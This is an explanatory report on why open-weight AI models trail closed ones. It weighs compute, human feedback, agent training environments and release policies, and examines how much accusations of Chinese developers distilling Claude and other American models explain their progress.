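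Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether efficiency could make up for a lack of compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A developer with little compute could try to invent better methods, borrow other companies' ideas, or train on the outputs of stronger models.

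Epoch argues that inventing better methods probably won't close the gap. Companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so those with more compute can test more ideas. They can also pay researchers more. Companies with large computing budgets developed most of the major advances, including reasoning models.

Borrowing ideas has clearly helped open developers. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some trained with much less compute. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. But closed developers can also borrow from what open ones publish. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and its rivals would keep improving in the meantime.

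Epoch thinks training on stronger models' outputs helps more, but probably not enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute. It suspects the gap in ability has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute has too, but calls this a weak guess. The gap in compute may soon grow. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where many of the leading open developers are based.

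A shortage of compute also limits how many people a developer can serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity.

### Did the gap close when open developers adopted RLHF?

A lack of human feedback does not seem to have been the main reason open models trailed closed ones. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on more than 1.4 million human comparisons in five rounds of RLHF, but Epoch's index put it 13 points below GPT-4, and it also trailed the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the four tests that Cloutier and colleagues used for this period, it averaged 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

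Meta's human raters, by contrast, had found Llama 2-Chat about level with ChatGPT on prompts that didn't involve coding or reasoning. RLHF may therefore have helped close the gap in how much people liked the answers without closing most of the gap in ability.

Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used. Meta had replaced PPO with DPO in its preference training since Llama 2, but it had already used human preferences heavily for that model. Compute had changed much more. Meta had probably also improved its data, so compute may not explain all of the improvement, but the improvement clearly didn't depend on adopting RLHF for the first time.

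*How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap was smallest after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3's base model, mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142, with only about a fifth more training compute. Post-training can therefore improve a model by as much as the usual gap between open and closed models, but most of this improvement probably came from training on checkable tasks rather than on human preferences.

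This history doesn't show that human feedback is unimportant. Developers of open models were using it throughout, and nobody has compared versions of a leading model trained with and without it. These indexes also consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so they would leave out much of what RLHF improves.

The effect of spending on human data is harder to assess. At $1 to $10 each, Meta's human comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost $1.4 million to $14 million, which a large company can easily afford. Data from doctors, lawyers or programmers costs more, and closed developers may buy much more of it than open ones. If expert data were a major cause, the gap should be widest in professional work that no program can check. The available indexes include too little of that work to test this.

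### User data and training environments

*How far behind are open models* speculates that large closed companies have more varied data, more business customers and more feedback from real use. They may also have more training environments, the simulated workplaces and software projects in which a model practices long tasks. These advantages should matter most for AI agents, which have to take many steps without help.

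Several tests do show larger gaps on such tasks. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It scored 89.3% on a knowledge test, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5. But it solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5% and Claude Opus 4, then about six months old, solved 46.9%. AISI later found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long attack against a simulated network.

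These results don't establish the cause. Long tasks also take more compute to train on, so a shortage of compute would produce the same pattern. AISI treated the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan.

Open models also trail closed ones outside agent tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on questions that test visual and spatial reasoning using photographs of partly assembled furniture. Lambert (2026) warns that describing the gap as a single distance hides which abilities are behind. An explanation that fits coding agents may not fit visual reasoning.

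### Unreleased models and decisions to release weights

These estimates compare models that companies have released or let others test. If closed developers have stronger models in private, the gap between the companies is larger than the gap between their products. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected cybersecurity defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model was also strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own.

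Delays before release have a similar effect. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Claude Fable 5 was released about 114 days after Anthropic's Mythos finished training. If a closed developer waits four months after training and an open developer waits one, an open model released three months after the closed one finished training six months after it.

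Missing test results can bias the estimates in the other direction. In October 2025, Epoch noted that it didn't yet have enough results to score some of the newest open models, so the gap probably looked larger than it was.

The gap also depends on which companies release their weights. Meta's releases helped narrow it in 2024, but Meta kept its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index. At the end of May, the best closed model led Muse Spark by about 4 points and the best open model by about 8. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, the gap would have roughly halved without any change in the technology.

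Other companies have also changed their release policies. Baidu moved from closed to open releases after DeepSeek-R1, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed and released many of the others. Releasing weights can especially help a developer that is short of compute, because other companies can then run the model on their own machines. Krywko describes this as a possible advantage for Moonshot. Developers with less compute may therefore be more likely to release their best models, which would keep open models behind even if openness had no effect on quality.

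## How much do open models owe to copying closed ones?

Some leading open models have probably gained a good deal from copying closed ones, but nobody has measured how much. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, or very roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's answers can reduce several-fold the compute needed to approach that model's abilities. But copying doesn't replace a developer's own reinforcement learning, and open models can now supply much of the same material.

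### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made its accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and listed what each had tried to collect:

- DeepSeek collected over 150,000 exchanges. They covered reasoning, the grading of answers against rubrics, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions.
- Moonshot collected over 3.4 million, on agents' reasoning and tool use, programming, data analysis and computer vision.
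- MiniMax collected over 13 million, on programming by agents and tool use.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is more than Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies combined.

On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further in a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They added StepFun and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, to the list, and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the collection, and gave no measurement of how much distillation had improved any model.

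Before the advisory came out, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) called the accusations baseless in a statement of July 27. It added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, though it named none. Moonshot gave a narrower denial. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited its design instead, as Li Yutong (2026) reported in China's *National Business Daily*. A developer could truthfully make that denial and still have used some of Claude's answers in training.

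It is fairly clear that some copying took place. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and several openly describe it. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. But these examples involved research projects or smaller models, so they show little about how the companies trained their best models.

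The dispute is mostly about how much the copying mattered. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and data. According to Li, even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of Kimi K3, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

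Most of those involved have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the models that others copied and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues in its report that the Chinese companies' quick progress shouldn't count as evidence against those limits, because the progress depends partly on American models. Two of the main sceptics, Nathan Lambert and Beren Millidge, have worked on open models trained partly on other models' output.

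### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange is a request and the model's response, and its length can vary enormously. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on the day of Anthropic's report, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset for Olmo 3, a fully open model that Lambert helped build, contains about 20 billion tokens. He thought a tenfold increase in that dataset would be reasonable, so a developer could use this much text.

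The same assumption gives very different results for each company:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.1 to 0.2 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 2 to 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 7 to 16 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 14 to 36 times |

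The comparison doesn't depend heavily on the assumed length. MiniMax's exchanges would match Olmo 3's dataset even if they averaged only about 1,500 tokens.

These totals may still overstate how much text the companies trained on. When an agent works on a program, much of each exchange can consist of files and test results that the user's software sends to the model. Lambert also notes that developers often use a strong model to clean or improve existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. According to the joint advisory, MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development, which may not have produced any training data. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own models, and the companies may have collected much more from OpenAI, Google and others.

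DeepSeek's share, 150,000 exchanges, is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that distillation was the core of its strategy. Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that the total across companies was significant. It said even a third of the tokens would exceed DeepSeek-R1's SFT dataset, which it put at 6.4 billion tokens, by orders of magnitude. A third would be about 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset, but DeepSeek's share was much smaller than a third and comes to fewer tokens than the dataset.

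A small dataset can still have a large effect if it contains the right examples. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models came to about 4 billion tokens, not much more than the upper estimate of what DeepSeek took from Claude. But DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude served several purposes, and Anthropic did not show which of them DeepSeek used to train a finished model.

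### What copied answers do in training

Lambert and Millidge both argue that copied answers mostly help a model get started. A developer uses them in SFT, or in a late stage of pre-training called mid-training, so that the model begins to solve a type of problem at least some of the time. Most of the later gain in reliability comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR has to use answers the model has just written, so a developer can't buy or copy them.

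Lambert expanded on this in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks copying helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. The developer can write some problems, collect a leading model's solutions and use them for a first round of SFT. Reaching the level of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 then takes much more work, including filtering, further examples and long reinforcement learning. He expects copying to matter less over time because developers now get more of a model's performance from reinforcement learning.

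Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, adds that the starting examples don't have to come from someone else's model. A developer can have its own model write many answers, keep the correct ones, train on those and repeat, though this takes more compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already learned to reason without copied examples at the start of its post-training. In Millidge's experience, the main difficulties in RLVR are ones that copied answers don't solve, such as building varied training tasks that the model can't cheat on and checking the results accurately.

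A closed model can supply the tasks and grades for reinforcement learning, though the answers must come from the model being trained. Anthropic reported that some of the collection of Claude's outputs was meant to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model. CNAS expects such grading to become more valuable as the work gets harder to check. A simple program can confirm a sum, but judging whether a large program still works properly after a rewrite takes a very capable grader.

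Lambert doubts that this use has mattered much so far. The numbers were small, a model like Claude Fable 5 costs too much to grade every answer in a large training run, and model-written grades are messy. He suspects that DeepSeek was running a small experiment or collecting data to train its own grader. Training its own grader would avoid most of the cost, because DeepSeek would pay for Claude's judgments only once.

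CNAS also argues that the companies' behavior shows how much they gain from copying, since skilled companies in fierce competition would be unlikely to go to such lengths for nothing. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that the companies found copying worth the cost. But copying was cheap compared with the alternatives, so they might have done it for a modest gain. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about Moonshot in *On Kimi K3*, where he also judges that copying from Claude clearly accounts for part of K3's success, but nowhere near all of it.

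The main alternative to copying is paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge points out that American developers spend billions of dollars on this, and describes it as distilling from humans. Chinese developers get similar material from American models because it is far cheaper. Millidge and CNAS agree that China's industry for expert data is less developed than America's. CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese companies depend on copying, while Millidge thinks they could build such an industry quickly if they had to, since China has plenty of experts. This disagreement is about how easily Chinese companies could replace what they copy, and it doesn't settle how much copying has helped them.

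### How much compute copying might save

Epoch AI has made the most explicit attempt to quantify the benefit of copying. It looked at three kinds of evidence and tentatively concluded that copying can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

In the first case, DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller Qwen models. Matching their scores without copying would have taken several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. Because the saving varies so widely between tests, we can't infer much from it about a model's general abilities.

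Epoch's second example was Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Its developers made many improvements besides using other models' outputs, so Epoch treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on the effect of copying in that case.

OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, but people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Such votes can hide large differences in ability, and Epoch notes that the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall. OpenAI also had full access to the larger models, including token probabilities that outsiders can't see, so a rival would probably gain less from distilling them.

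The three examples measure different things: pre-training compute, training tokens and model size. None of them involves a Chinese developer copying a closed American model. Even so, they suggest that the benefit could be large without being decisive. If copying cut the compute a developer needed by a factor of four, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute could do about as well as one that had 40% and didn't copy, which would still leave it behind the rival.

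Moonshot says that design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Its rivals have surely become more efficient too, but if the figure is roughly right, Moonshot's engineering and its copying could have contributed gains of similar size.

### Whether the teacher came out in time

A model can only learn from a teacher that already exists, which rules out some of the stronger claims. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. That month, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused the company of using Claude Fable 5 to develop it, and the joint advisory later repeated the accusation. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had become available on July 1, and joked that building a leading model in 15 days must be a world record.

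*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts Fable 5's launch 37 days before K3's, which means around June 9. But eWeek reports that the model came under restrictions on June 12, so Moonshot may have had ordinary access to it for only about 18 of those days.

That was too little time for Fable's answers to have affected K3's pre-training. Epoch uses three months as a typical length for a new training run, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The answers could have been used only in a late round of post-training. Lambert thinks they probably had no effect on K3 or GLM-5.2, though they could help later models. For example, Moonshot had almost five months between Fable's launch and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

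The timing doesn't rule out all copying by K3, because Moonshot could have learned from older models. The advisory lists 17 models besides Fable, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. One of the 17, GPT-OSS-20B, is an open OpenAI model that anyone can download.

The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a more serious problem with dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek updated both. As written, though, the list can't explain how the original R1 learned to reason.

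China's Ministry of Commerce argues that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies. The short interval makes it hard to copy the newest American model, but each Chinese model could still have learned from the previous American one.

### Copying from open models

Developers can now copy good open models as well as closed ones. Millidge says that Chinese developers also copy one another, and CNAS warns that once one of them has copied an ability from an American model, the rest can get it from that company's open weights. A developer that has never used Claude could therefore still benefit from it indirectly.

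American developers learn from Chinese models in the same way. In the best-documented case, NVIDIA took millions of mathematics answers from DeepSeek's models for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and later used Kimi K3 as the main source of reasoning examples for Nemotron 3.5 Super. If the agencies are right about K3, Nemotron 3.5 Super has learned indirectly from Claude. NVIDIA could use the Chinese models openly because their developers had released the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

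Other American companies use Chinese models without necessarily training on their answers. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have built products on them. Fortune (2026) attributes the popularity of Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 among Silicon Valley programmers to strong coding at a much lower price than Claude's. Such adoption shows that the models are useful, but it isn't the kind of copying discussed here.

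The American industry is divided as a result. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with the unauthorized collection of data. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Caixin Global reports that Meta then released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and highlighted its use of distillation throughout training.

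So much copying makes it hard to tell which models a given model learned from. One method compares the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch notes that such comparisons seem to show DeepSeek switching from OpenAI's models to Google's as a source of training text, but it isn't sure how much weight to give them. Another clue is that some models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to SFT on Claude's text. Researchers have started to test detection methods more carefully. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses students trained on the answers of known teachers to check whether a method identifies the right teacher. Even a reliable method wouldn't show how much a student gained from its teacher.

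### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to train a model twice, with and without the copied answers, and keep everything else the same. No one has published such a test for a leading open model. CNAS explains that outsiders lack the base model, the developer's own data and the copied data, and estimates that full training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

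The developers could run this comparison for much less. If the copied answers entered only in post-training, they could start both versions from the same base model and repeat just the later stages. But they have little reason to publish the result, particularly if it showed that copying had helped a lot.

Outsiders can't use benchmark scores to measure the effect of copying either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science and lag on abstract puzzles. We would expect this pattern if Chinese developers had copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but also if they had put their limited resources into the most useful skills.

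Small experiments are possible, and a good one would vary reinforcement learning as well as copying. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing all four combinations when two parts of a system have changed, because the value of one may depend on the other. The CL-bench experiment, in which models learned to use new information in their prompts, happens to provide all four:

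| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without copied answers | 13.7 | 16.9 |
| With copied answers | 22.8 | 24.6 |

Copying added 9.1 points without reinforcement learning and 7.7 points with it. Reinforcement learning added 3.2 points without copying and 1.8 points after it. On this skill, copying did much more than provide a starting point for the model. The result is evidence against Lambert and Millidge's view as a general rule, but it comes from one narrow skill and from far less reinforcement learning than leading developers use. The teacher was also a Qwen model, so the student did not copy directly from an American one.

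Comparing a model trained on copied answers with one trained without them or any substitute would also exaggerate how much a developer would lose without access to closed models. The developer would use the next best source, such as answers from open models, its own model's best answers, or work by paid experts. A fair test would therefore include a third version trained on one of these substitutes, with the same number of examples and the same compute. If it did nearly as well, both sides would be partly right, because the copied answers would have helped a great deal but the developer could have managed without them.

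A rougher test may come if copying gets harder. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios predicted in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice. If closed developers cut off most of the copying, and copying is the core of their rivals' strategy, the best Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year. A growing gap would be ambiguous, because new limits on chip exports could have the same effect, so an unchanged gap would be more informative.
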